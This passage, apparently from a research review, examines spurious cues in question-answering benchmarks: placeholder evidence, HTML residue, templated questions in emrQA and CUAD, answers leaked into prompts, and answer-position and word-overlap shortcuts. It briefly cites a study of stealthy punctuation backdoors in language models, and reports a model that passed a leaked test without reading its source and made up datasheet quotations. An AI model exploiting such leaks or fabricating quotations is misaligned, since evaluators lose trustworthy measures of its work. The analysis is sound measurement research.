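DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT models trained on the placeholder version, with five random seeds each, all reached an F1 of 1.000 for the NEI label when the test also used placeholders. When the test used near-miss or cited text, all 15 runs scored 0.000 because they never predicted NEI.

Each test had 177 cases, and 61 of them were NEI, so the placeholder's coverage was 34.5%. If a model gets all 61 right with placeholders but wrong with related text, and its other answers stay the same, its accuracy falls by 34.5 points. Not all of this loss is inflation, because the related text also makes the cases harder.

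Some of the near-miss and cited text might have settled the claim, in which case the models would have been right not to answer NEI. Two annotators therefore checked 250 candidates. They judged 223 insufficient and classed 195 of those as hard, meaning that the text was related to the claim. The held-out test set contained 54 of the hard candidates. The placeholder-trained model labelled none of these 54 as NEI, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 6.6%. It gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%, and in most cases it wrongly answered that the evidence supported the claim.

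The table gives the share of these 54 cases that models recognised after different kinds of training. Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that can do the task from a prompt alone.

| NEI cases in training | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | – | 96.3% |
| Placeholder | 0% | 1.1% |
| Predictable position | 0% | – |
| Random | 21.6% | – |
| Cited | 67.9% | – |
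| Near miss | 69.1% | – |
| Placeholder, position and random | 17.8% | – |
| Near miss and cited | 77.0% | 90.0% |
| All five | 91.5% | 85.6% |

The prompted Qwen model did well partly because it chose NEI too often, in 45.3% of test cases when the correct share was 34.5%. Even so, fine-tuning on placeholders almost eliminated an ability it already had. DeBERTa also learned little about insufficient evidence from random text. Placeholders did no obvious harm to DeBERTa when the training data also included related but insufficient text. In smaller tests on two Wikipedia datasets, FEVER and HoVer, a placeholder-trained model again fell from 1.000 to 0.000.

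The zeros are less surprising given that all real text in the placeholder version's training data had the label "support" or "refute", so nothing in training taught a model to give real text the third label. The marker had two tokens and the random text averaged 182, so the experiment also can't show whether the models recognised the marker's words or only its length. Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose an unrealistic placeholder to produce a clear case of a shortcut. Their experiment shows how badly a perfect score can mislead, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in real benchmarks.

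For a span reader that can abstain, abstaining is similar to choosing the third label. If all its unanswerable training questions come with a placeholder, the reader can learn to abstain when it sees the placeholder without learning to check whether a related passage contains the answer. In the SQuAD 2.0 experiment, automatically generated unanswerable questions were much easier than human-written ones, which is consistent with this. The NEI-CAP results do not apply to how a reader chooses among spans once it has decided to answer.

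### Residue from web pages and PDFs

Most passages pass through a converter before they reach a benchmark, and converters add and remove formatting marks. According to Freeburg, trafilatura, a tool that extracts text from web pages, keeps list marks by default but drops heading signs. C4, a large web corpus, kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, which removed headings. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists the errors of document parsers, which include turning a full sentence into a heading, dropping bullets and setting plain words in bold.

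Such errors could coincide with answers if a benchmark combined two sources processed by different converters. Suppose one source supplied most of the answerable questions and its converter kept bullets, while the other converter dropped them. A model could then learn to abstain when a passage had no bullets, much as the pneumonia model learned to rely on the metal token.

Leftover formatting can also influence which questions a dataset contains, now that language models write many of them. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) inserted copies of one block of text at regular intervals into three document collections. The block resembled badly cleaned HTML, with tags, invented identifiers, numbers and repeated names. Six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters then wrote questions and other requests about random excerpts. A judge model identified the text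 each request was based on, and the researchers counted how often it was the inserted block.

They compared three ways of generating questions. The figures are averages over the six models.

| How the model chose what to ask about | One machine-learning paper | Records of ten patients | 16 research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four questions at once, on different aspects | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
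| One assigned sentence per question | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Larger models did not reliably generate fewer questions about the block. On the 16 research papers, when no sentence was assigned, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, generated questions about the block 69.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. Assigning a sentence to each question reduced the rate for Qwen3-32B to 13.9%.

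The markup alone doesn't explain these rates. The block was full of names and numbers, which are easy to ask about in any format. It also appeared often. In a separate count, with 30 copies per collection, 54–67% of the excerpts contained at least half a block. A few fragments of HTML in a real dataset would attract far fewer questions.

Another test came closer to isolating the effect of presentation. The researchers chose a short, unremarkable paragraph in each excerpt and placed the line "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above it. The share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its text had not changed. Because the added line states that the paragraph is important as well as marking it visually, even this test does not measure the effect of formatting alone.

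Both experiments measured what the questions asked about, not how well a reader answered them. In a span benchmark built from such questions, many gold spans would lie inside the residue, and a fine-tuned reader could learn to search near HTML tags. The claim about the reader is a conjecture, because Alimaskina and colleagues did not train a span reader.

### Evidence from established span benchmarks

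Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* that text classifiers can learn to respond to punctuation that people barely notice. But no published study seems to have removed a leftover formatting mark from an established span benchmark and reported the score with and without it, so there is little direct evidence that such marks inflate published scores.

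*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) ran ablations that altered the wording of SQuAD, HotpotQA and other benchmarks but not their formatting. *Adapting Pre-trained Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) removed index numbers from the passage, and its models did much worse without them. Those models answer by writing the index numbers of the text they select, so the numbers are part of the method rather than a leftover from annotation.

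The closest comparison comes from *WebSRC*, a benchmark of about 400,000 questions on 6,400 web pages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether models understand page structure. They trained one set of readers on text with all the HTML tags deleted. As *TIE* (2022) explains, another set received the tags as special tokens and scored much higher. The tags help to show, for example, which price belongs to which car, so a reader that uses them is doing what the benchmark is meant to test.

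Part of that advantage could still be spurious. Chen and colleagues asked each question about many pages of the same website, which shared one HTML structure, and wrote rules to extract the answers automatically. They also kept the class and id attributes of the tags, which often describe a tag's content. A model could learn that the answer to a question about price always sits in the same tag on a given site. This shortcut would help only if the test set included pages from sites in the training set. Comparing results with all tags and with no tags can't distinguish the shortcut from a real understanding of the page.

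## Question templates and pointers as cues

Cues can also appear in the question, or in anything else a benchmark puts in the prompt besides the passage. A template is a fixed wording with a slot that a program fills many times, such as "What is the dosage of |medication|?". A pointer is information about where the answer is, such as a page number, a section name, a quoted phrase or a string that the answer must contain.

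A template becomes a cue when one wording always goes with one kind of answer. If every dosage question has the same form, a fine-tuned model can learn that this form calls for a line with a dose in it, and then look for the line that names the right drug. It would do just as well if a code such as "D7" replaced the words "What is the dosage of". Because such a model treats the wording as a label, it may fail when a doctor asks "How much insulin is she on?" Templates are common in synthetic benchmarks such as bAbI, but they also appear in datasets of real documents.

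A pointer reduces how much text a model has to search. If it gives the page number of the answer, the model has to read only that page, and if it gives the exact phrase, the model doesn't have to search at all.

### emrQA

Clinical notes are private, and only people with medical training can annotate them well. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, therefore generated questions from labels that already existed. The labels came from i2b2, a series of research challenges for which experts had marked drugs, doses, medical problems and tests in patients' notes. The team worked in four steps:

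1. They gathered about 6,700 questions, most of them from medical experts who had worked through patient records, and the rest mainly from a poll of doctors.
2. A program replaced the medical terms with slots such as |medication| or |problem|. Experts corrected the roughly 2,000 results, which left 680 templates.
3. A physician matched each template to a logical form, a formal statement of what the question asks for. The 680 templates needed only 94 forms, or about seven wordings for each.
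4. A program filled the slots from the i2b2 labels and took the answer from the label that the logical form specified. If the labels in a note linked nitroglycerin to 40 mg, the program could ask for the dosage of nitroglycerin.

This produced 455,837 question–answer pairs from 2,425 notes. The recorded answer to the nitroglycerin question is the whole line of the note that contains the label, rather than "40 mg". Pampari and colleagues chose whole lines because doctors need the context. For example, "Is the patient's hypertension controlled?" has no simple yes or no answer if the condition changes during treatment, so the dataset gives lines such as "Hypertension-borderline today".

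*Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) examined the two main span-selection parts of emrQA, Medication and Relation. Medication has 222,957 questions from 80 templates, or about 2,800 per template, and Relation has 904,592 questions from 139 templates, or about 6,500 per template.

Medical experts checked the recorded answers by writing their own for 50 questions from each part. The recorded answers matched the experts' exactly for 92% of the Relation questions (F1 95.4) but only 26% of the Medication questions (F1 74.7). Many sentences in the Medication notes run over several lines, so a single line often contains only part of a sentence. In one case the right answer is "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but the recorded answer leaves out the first four words and includes an unrelated remark that the patient had no fever by discharge.

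Several results suggest that the questions were easy. In the same samples, 96% of the Medication answers and all the Relation answers contained the key phrase of the question, because the program had taken both from the same labels. DocReader, a neural reader from 2017, reached an F1 of 70.5 on Medication and 94.9 on Relation, almost as high as the experts' scores. BERT and two medical versions of it did slightly worse. Pampari and colleagues had estimated that 39% of the questions needed medical knowledge, but when Yue and colleagues looked at 100 of DocReader's errors, they found only two that might have come from a lack of that knowledge. Most of the other errors were due to the dataset. For example, some predictions contained the key information but had different boundaries from the recorded answer.

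DocReader also did about as well after training on 20% of the Medication questions or 5% of the Relation questions. This result is not strong evidence of a shortcut. The researchers sampled questions within each note, so the reader still saw every training note and probably every template, and 5% of the Relation training set is around 30,000 questions. A reader that understood the notes would also gain little from more questions of the same kind.

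The best test of the templates used 50 new questions that medical experts wrote about notes from MIMIC-III, a separate collection of hospital records. Twelve used emrQA's templates with new medical terms, 21 paraphrased its questions, and 17 were of a kind not found in emrQA, such as which chemotherapy drugs a patient is receiving. The readers had been trained on emrQA's Relation subset.

| Test questions | Number | DocReader F1 | ClinicalBERT F1 |
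|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA's own test set | – | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| New notes, emrQA template | 12 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| New notes, paraphrased question | 21 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| New notes, new kind of question | 17 | 35.4 | 48.8 |

The first drop, of 20 points or more, can't be due to the wording, because the template stayed the same. The notes were new, and people had chosen the answers, so the spans may have followed different conventions. One would expect a label detector to show the further drop of 11 to 14 points on paraphrased questions. But with only 12 questions in one group and 21 in the other, a few unusually hard questions could produce a gap of that size. A cleaner test would ask the same question about the same note in both wordings.

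Even so, the templates are a spurious cue under this report's definition if the aim is to answer questions the way doctors ask them. Every question in emrQA comes from a template, so coverage is 100% and the gain formula puts no useful limit on how much the templates could add to a score.

### CUAD

CUAD's questions vary even less, since they have no slot to fill. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had law students label 41 types of clause that matter in contract review across 510 commercial contracts, and had lawyers check the labels. Each type has one question, made up of its name, a short description and a request for the parts of the contract that relate to it. For "Governing Law", the description is a question about which state or country's law governs the contract. Often the correct response is that the contract has no such clause.

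One defence of CUAD's fixed question templates is that they suit the dataset's intended use, contract review. A lawyer who reviews a hundred contracts looks for the same clauses in each and has no reason to reword the query. A model that has learned to treat the "Governing Law" question as a code for one type of clause is therefore the intended product, and the template is not a spurious cue for this purpose.

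The defence covers only the 41 types, though. A good score on CUAD would not show that a model can answer a lawyer's questions about anything else, or that it understood the wording of those 41 questions. Its use of the wording could be tested by replacing each question with an arbitrary code in both training and test data. If the score did not change, the wording would be contributing nothing to it, and it would be misleading to describe the result as question answering. The defence also does not excuse reliance on other regularities, such as where a clause usually appears in company filings to the US securities regulator, the source of all the contracts.

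There is little sign that the fixed questions made CUAD easy. The best of the original models, DeBERTa-xlarge, had a precision of only 44% when set to find 80% of the labelled clauses. More training data also helped another model, whose area under the precision–recall curve rose from 27.6 to 42.6 (out of 100) with ten times as many contracts. The contrast with emrQA is imperfect because Hendrycks and colleagues removed whole contracts, whereas the emrQA experiment kept every note and removed questions.

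Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), in *LexGLUE*, considered CUAD for their collection of legal benchmarks and left it out. They had simplified the task by giving the model a single paragraph that was certain to contain an answer, and by dropping answers of more than 128 words. Their models still scored only about 10–20% in token F1, and none got a single exact match. When they read through the annotations, they found several problems:

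- Some answers are a company name or a date and others are a whole paragraph, which seem to need different models and different scores.
- A single type can have both. For "Parties", annotators marked a company's name in some places and a long phrase defining the parties in others.
- Some answers are indirect, such as "Franchisee" in place of the company's name.
- Some are partly or wholly blacked out, such as a date of which only "1996" remains.

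Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that these faults made the models look worse than they were. Their reasons did not include the fixed questions, which they mention only in a footnote. There they note that a CUAD question is more like a prompt than a natural question because it comes from a closed set of 41. The models scored 10–20 points in their version of the task, so the template can't have added more than that.

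Clause detection also requires a model to return nothing when a contract lacks the clause. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested this with an older RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on CUAD. The 102 test contracts and 41 questions make 4,182 pairs, of which 2,938 have no labelled answer. Tekin set a confidence threshold for each clause type, aiming to find 90% of the labelled passages in a sample of training contracts. On the test contracts, the model found 82.2% of the labelled passages, but it also returned text for 1,335 (45.4%) of the pairs with no labelled answer.

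The thresholds explain much of this result, although a detector that had learned only what a type of clause looks like, and returned the nearest match, would also make such errors. For 12 types, no threshold met the 90% target, so Tekin's rule used the lowest one available, which accepted almost anything. The model returned text for all 95 contracts without a non-disparagement clause, but for only 2.9% of the 70 without an insurance clause and none of the 19 without a governing-law clause. Every type has a fixed question, including those with few errors, so fixed wording alone can't explain the errors.

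CUAD can't test abstention for some clause types. Every test contract has a document name and names its parties, so a model that always answers those two questions is never penalized for failing to abstain. Only nine of the 41 types have at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it, Tekin's minimum for measuring both how well a model finds a clause and how well it abstains when there is none. Tekin also warns that the model may have trained on the contracts used to set the thresholds, and that earlier work on the project had involved access to the test file.

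### Pointers from users and pointers from annotators

Some pointers are a normal part of a request. In software, a model may have to read a bug report and find the file that needs to change. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) checked 199 bug reports from a benchmark and found that 63 (31.7%) contained the name or path of a correct file, as did 57 of 199 comparable reports from outside the benchmark (28.6%). People who report bugs often know which file is at fault, so the pointers do not seem to come from how the benchmark was made. Removing those reports would also have a drawback, because the ones that remained after the audit's exclusions were much shorter, at 172 words against 328.

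A pointer can also come from the answer key. Ye and Lin (2026) describe such a leak in their own benchmark in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*. They were testing language models that use search and page-reading tools to find values in the datasheets of electronic components. The main test had 25 items, such as finding the supply voltage of a pressure sensor. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the required substrings, typically a number and a unit.

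Each item had a single record holding the information meant for the model and the information meant for the scorer. The program that wrote the prompts converted the entire record to text. The model could therefore pass by copying from its prompt, which included the source page, the exact words of the datasheet, the required substrings, the correct value and the margin of error the scorer would accept.

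The records also leaked the answers less obviously, through the free-text description that identified the quantity in question. The people who wrote these descriptions had often paraphrased the answer. Most of the descriptions revealed the number, and several revealed the page. Removing the scorer's fields from the prompt would not have fixed this, because the model was supposed to see the description.

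A code review found both leaks late in development. Ye and Lin rewrote the descriptions and changed the program to pass on only the fields on an approved list. They also restated an item whose operating condition happened to be the same number as the answer, added 12 automatic tests to stop the leaks from returning, and then reran everything.

All the accuracy figures they report are from after the fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in each of three runs. Qwen3.6-27B got 23, 19 and 15, mostly because it often ended a run without submitting an answer. With its reasoning mode off, it got 25, 24 and 24. Without scores from before the fix, nobody can calculate how much the leak added, but it can't have raised Claude's or GPT-5.1's scores on these items, since both models got perfect scores without it.

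The leak may still have hidden a serious failure. During development, Ye and Lin noticed that an earlier Qwen model was passing without opening the datasheet. They found that a formatting setting had blocked its tools, which explains why it did not read the document but not how it got the values right. The prompts at that time still contained the answers. When Ye and Lin later took the documents away from all three models, with the leaks closed, Qwen3.6 got none of the 25 right, GPT-5.1 got one and Claude got seven. The leaked prompt is therefore a likely source of the earlier answers, although the earlier model made up its quotations from the datasheet even though the prompt contained the real text, which fits this explanation less well.

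Rerunning the models could not undo every effect of the leak, because Ye and Lin had chosen the items and required substrings before the leak was fixed, and may have made choices that suited models that could see the answers. To check this, they asked a second person to work out the substrings from the datasheets alone. That person agreed with them on 21 of the 25 items, differed on two and gave no answer for two. However, the instructions for this check revealed one of the real answers by using it as a formatting example.

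*Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) reports the same mistake in a test where a script copied each task's success criteria into the prompt word for word. The researchers found this leak only after they had closed another one, in the error messages, and the results had not changed as expected. They recommend a program that takes every correct value from the scorer and searches for it in every field the model can see. This search would catch a number in a description, but not a page reference or a loose paraphrase.

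### Checking questions that a model wrote

A language model that writes questions is usually given the source text, and sometimes the answer, and parts of either can end up in the question.

In *SPARK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 234,000 questions from scientific papers to train other models. Each question had to make sense without its paper, so they used 21 search patterns to find references to the source and discarded any question that matched. The patterns cover phrases such as "the authors", "the provided text", "supporting evidence" and "the text states", and mentions of parts of the document. According to a later check, 98.55% of the questions were self-contained before the final round of quality control, compared with 92.39% in the best of the older datasets. Human experts judged 98% of a sample of 300 to be self-contained.

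The filter would need changes for extractive question answering, where the model has the passage and "according to the text" doesn't help it find the answer. The useful patterns would be those that match references to parts of the document, such as "in the second table", because these point to the answer's location. Fixed patterns will miss a question that repeats a distinctive phrase from the passage without mentioning the text, and they will reject a harmless question about a study that the passage describes.

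In *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh, 2026), a language model wrote questions to help other models extract facts from clinical texts, and revised them over several rounds according to how well they worked. It had access to the correct answers throughout, so it might write "Is the patient's hemoglobin 7.2 g/dL?" when the task was to extract that value. A second model checked every set of questions and rewrote any that contained an answer.

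Before this correction, 42–55% of the rounds on four datasets produced at least one question that leaked an answer, and 45–65% of the samples had such a question at some point. Sharif and colleagues then read 600 of the corrected sets and found a leak in five, or 0.83%. They call this the checker's false negative rate, but many of the 600 sets probably had no leak to begin with, so the share of leaks that the checker missed must be higher. They also checked only for missed leaks, so the original counts may include some questions that leaked nothing.

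A question can point to the answer without containing it. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has four bad reactions to a drug. Asking one general question finds two of them, while asking separately about different kinds of symptom finds all four. If the model chose those kinds because it had seen the answers, each question reveals that the patient had a symptom of that kind.

The scores are consistent with this. On the development data, human-written questions gave an average F1 of 61.7 across the four datasets and five extraction models. Questions from a language model that had not seen the answers gave 46.1. When the same model could see the answers, its questions gave 74.9 on the first attempt and 80.3 after revision. Sharif and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that good questions matter, and some of it may be. But they also trained smaller models on the revised questions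 and had them write new ones for the test data without seeing the answers. Those questions gave an F1 of 62.7 at best, against 61.3 for human-written ones, so most of the 18.6-point advantage on the development data had disappeared.

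## Answer position and word overlap as cues, and why models learn them

Even a benchmark with clean passages and varied questions can contain cues if its answers tend to fall in the same part of the passage, or if its questions repeat the words of the sentence that holds the answer. Only answer position is a structural cue, since word overlap lies in the wording, but experiments that compare the two help explain why models learn shortcuts.

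### Answer position

In SQuAD, 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers (32%) are in the first sentence of the paragraph, more than in any other sentence. A fine-tuned model can easily learn this pattern, because it gives every word in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. A model such as BERT also receives an embedding of each word's position, so training can raise the probabilities of early words regardless of their meaning.

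In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained three readers only on the 28,263 questions whose answers are in the first sentence. They then tested the readers on the full development set, where about two-thirds of the answers are in later sentences. For comparison, they trained the same readers on a random sample of equal size. The table gives F1 on the development set.

| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
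|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Random sample | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| First-sentence answers only, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

After training on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage, BERT still scored 85.8 on development questions of the same kind, but only 12.1 on the rest. Shuffling the sentences of each training passage restored most of the lost score, as the last row shows. Shuffling changes where the answers appear but not the questions or answers themselves, so the questions did not cause the drop. Encoding the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, as XLNet does, helped only a little.

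Ko and colleagues also found a way to correct the readers without changing the passages. They calculated how often the training answers fell in each sentence and built that preference into the training. If pᵢ is the reader's probability for word i, and bᵢ is the share of training answers that fall in that word's sentence, the probability used in training is

p̂ᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(g × bᵢ),

where g is a strength that the reader learns to set for each example. In the biased training set, bᵢ is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for all others. Because the extra factor already favours the first sentence, the reader gains little by learning the same preference, and has to learn what distinguishes the answer from other words. At test time the factor is dropped and only pᵢ counts.

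This raised BERT's F1 from 37.5 to 81.6, close to the 85.1 of the random sample. The gain depended on g, the strength of the factor. With g fixed at 1, words in the first sentence get only 2.7 times more weight, and BERT's F1 reached 42.2. When the model could set g itself, g averaged 7.4, which multiplies the weight of those words by about 1,700.

These results come from a training set that Ko and colleagues skewed on purpose, so they don't show that position inflates scores on SQuAD itself. BERT trained on the whole dataset scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others, and the correction made almost no difference. SQuAD apparently has enough answers in later sentences to keep a model from relying on the first. A dataset with a stronger skew could be a problem, especially if its test set has the same skew, because relying on position would then raise the score. A model can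 also learn to favor later sentences. On Natural Questions, BERT scored 56.8 after training only on first-sentence answers and 49.6 after training only on later ones, against 78.8 with the full training set.

### Word overlap and answer type

A reader can also find many answers by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then picking the phrase in it that fits the question word. For the Lourdes question, the first step leads to the sentence with "Virgin Mary", "Lourdes" and "1858", and the second leads to Saint Bernadette Soubirous, the only person in that sentence not already named in the question. A program could answer correctly this way without using the meaning of "appeared to".

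*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD in which the question matches the passage even more closely. The passage contains "Finding the key bed in these situations may help determine", and the question begins "Finding what helps to determine". The answer is "the key bed", which the question replaces with "what".

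Word overlap is partly a legitimate guide. The answer to a question about 1858 is often near a mention of 1858, and people skim documents for such words. Overlap becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it without checking that the sentence answers the question. An ordinary test doesn't show whether a model checks if the best-matching sentence is nearly always the right one, so some researchers add distractor sentences that match the question better than the right sentence does.

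Some of the overlap also arises because SQuAD's crowdworkers could see the passage as they wrote the questions. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that, on average, 53% of the words in a SQuAD question also occur in the passage, along with 20% of its two-word sequences. The figures for OneStop, a reading dataset with passages of similar length, are 46% and 12%. These figures measure overlap with the whole passage, so they don't show how often matching words lead to the sentence containing the answer. An ablation that keeps only the sentence most similar to the question tests that more directly.

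Answer type is a similar cue. Knowing that "when" calls for a date is part of understanding the question, but if the passage contains only one date, a model can find the answer from the word "when" alone.

### Why training favours shortcuts

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how models learn shortcuts. No existing dataset recorded which questions had a shortcut, so they made two sets of paired examples from SQuAD. Each pair has a shortcut version, which a simple trick can solve, and a challenging version, which requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

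The first set has 7,072 pairs and tests answer type. Lai and colleagues took questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept a question only if it now shared few words with the answer sentence. The challenging version uses the original passage. For the shortcut version, they kept the answer sentence but deleted any others that mentioned something of the type the question asks for. For example, one question asks where the president of Brazil lives. The original passage mentions both the Palácio da Alvorada, described as "the presidential residence", and the Monumental Axis, a different place in the same city. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about the Axis, so only one place name remains.

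The second set has 8,514 pairs and tests word overlap. Each pair starts from a question that shares at least 75% of its main words with the answer sentence, and that sentence is reworded instead of the question. The challenging passage contains only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original, which lets a reader answer by matching words.

The researchers checked a sample of 80 examples by hand and found 76 answerable. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 answerable shortcut versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable challenging versions required recognising the paraphrase.

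Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures with different shares of shortcut examples. On the answer-type set, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions was 69 when it trained only on challenging examples and 55 when 90% of its training examples were shortcut versions. Its score on shortcut questions changed much less. They conclude that shortcut examples keep a model from learning to recognise paraphrases. But the training set stayed the same size, so the 90% mixture had only about 630 challenging examples, and this shortage may have caused some of the fall. Training on those 630 alone would show how much.

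A second experiment measured how hard each version is to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training examples after 250 steps with shortcut versions and 350 with challenging ones. The researchers also hid part of BERT's last layer from the component that picks the span. To reach an F1 of 91, BERT needed 96 of the layer's 768 units with shortcut versions and 384 with challenging ones. The rest of the network was intact, so this measures how much information choosing the span requires, not how large a model must be.

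Finally, they tracked both scores while training on mixtures of shortcut and challenging examples. The score on shortcut questions at first rose much faster than the score on challenging ones, even when only 10% of the training examples were shortcut versions. In that mixture, BiDAF's gap between the two scores on the answer-type set peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on challenging questions. With 90% shortcut versions, its score on challenging questions hardly changed for the next 800 steps. A gap alone is weak evidence, because a passage with fewer wrong candidates is easier for any reader. Which type the models learned first and how the mixture affected learning are more informative.

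Lai and colleagues attribute these results to how training works. Each step changes the model in the direction that most reduces its average error, so the model quickly learns a rule that solves many examples at once. After that, the solved examples contribute little to training, and the model improves further only through the examples that the rule gets wrong.

A rough calculation shows why the mix of shortcut and challenging examples matters. A reader's loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct starting word. A blind guess in a 120-word passage has a loss of 4.8. Suppose the reader learns to look for a phrase of the right type, and then gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 in shortcut examples (a loss of 0.05) and 0.5 in challenging examples with two candidates (a loss of 0.69).

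| Shortcut examples in training | Average loss once the reader has the rule | Further reduction from solving the challenging examples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Whether 10% or 90% of the examples are shortcut examples, the rule removes most of the original loss of 4.8, so the model learns it first. But learning to read the challenging examples reduces the loss about nine times as much when 10% are shortcut examples as when 90% are.

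### Which shortcuts models learn most easily

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three shortcuts on SQuAD and Natural Questions:

- position: look for the answer in the first sentence
- word matching: look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
- type matching: pick the only named entity of the right type in the passage

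Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where answer position, word matching and type matching all led to the right answer, so the training data did not favour any of the three rules. They then tested the models on questions where only one rule worked. On both datasets, both models scored highest when that rule was position, and their scores on those questions climbed steeply within the first few hundred training steps. The models had learned a mixture of rules, though, because they also scored higher where only word matching or type matching worked than where no rule did.

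To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues estimated its minimum description length. They trained a model on a small first portion of the questions, recorded how well it predicted the next portion, retrained it on both, and continued through the whole set. The total is

L = Σ −log₂ p(gold answer),

where each p comes from a model that has trained only on earlier portions. A low total means that the model could predict answers well after few examples. Each training set contained only questions where one rule worked and the other two failed. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits, which are comparable within a dataset but not between datasets.

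| Shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

On Natural Questions, position is clearly the easiest cue to learn. The SQuAD results are less consistent. BERT's totals for position and word matching differ by 0.29, not much more than the variation between training runs, and word matching was easiest for RoBERTa.

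In the last experiment, Shinoda and colleagues tested how many counterexamples (questions where a rule fails) a training set needs before a model stops relying on the rule. They trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 100%. For the position rule, when counterexamples made up 70% of the training questions, BERT scored equally well on questions where the rule worked and where it failed. In the full SQuAD training set, 68% of answers are outside the first sentence, which fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT showed no gap between the two after training on the full set.

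For word matching and type matching, BERT scored higher on questions where the rule worked, at almost every proportion of counterexamples in the training data. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that adding counterexamples is not enough to remove these two shortcuts, and that the training method may have to change as well. But equal scores may be the wrong goal, because a reader using no shortcuts might still do better on the questions where the rule works. A question is easier for anyone, including a person, if the answer sentence resembles it or if the passage has only one possible candidate.

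The same doubt applies to their broader claim that an easily learned shortcut takes fewer counterexamples to displace. They cite a study of grammatical tasks by Lovering and others in which models needed more counterexamples, not fewer, to handle such examples well when the cue was easier to extract. The two studies used different criteria for success, so they don't directly contradict each other, but neither gives a proportion of counterexamples that dataset makers could safely adopt for every cue.

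### Prompted models

A prompted model can use shortcuts even if it was never trained on the benchmark. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which are habits from pretraining and later tuning, from "acquired" ones, which come from worked examples in the prompt.

Lai and colleagues' account might apply to word overlap, since matching repeated words is a simple rule that often works in ordinary text. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism may let pretrained networks recognise overlap from the start. In their multiple-choice tests, BERT and RoBERTa used overlap early in training and only later came to rely more on words associated with correct options. This evidence is indirect, and the experiments did not track the order of learning during pretraining.

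Where the answer appears now has only a weak effect on large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions from MLQA, a multilingual span benchmark. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five places in the list. In English, the difference in exact match between the best and worst places was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a difference of two points could be chance. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. DeepSeek-V4 still varied by 6.2 points in Arabic. The scores of two DeepSeek models varied less across positions when the models reasoned at length before answering.

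Unlike the test by Ko and colleagues, this one put answers in no pattern that a model could learn, so the differences show only that models read some places better than others, usually the beginning and the end. This weakness can still affect benchmark scores. GPT-5.2's English score would be 2.1 points higher if every answer were in its best place instead of its worst.

Worked examples can make position bias worse. Li and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions by moving the correct option from A to D. Adding five examples to the prompt increased the difference between the best and worst positions from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but reduced it from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. It is not yet known whether a few examples with first-sentence answers would similarly affect span selection.

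Song and colleagues concluded from earlier studies that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they learn more from the examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that larger models are less prone to shortcuts based on answer position, but many of the earlier studies, unlike theirs, deliberately put a misleading pattern in the examples.

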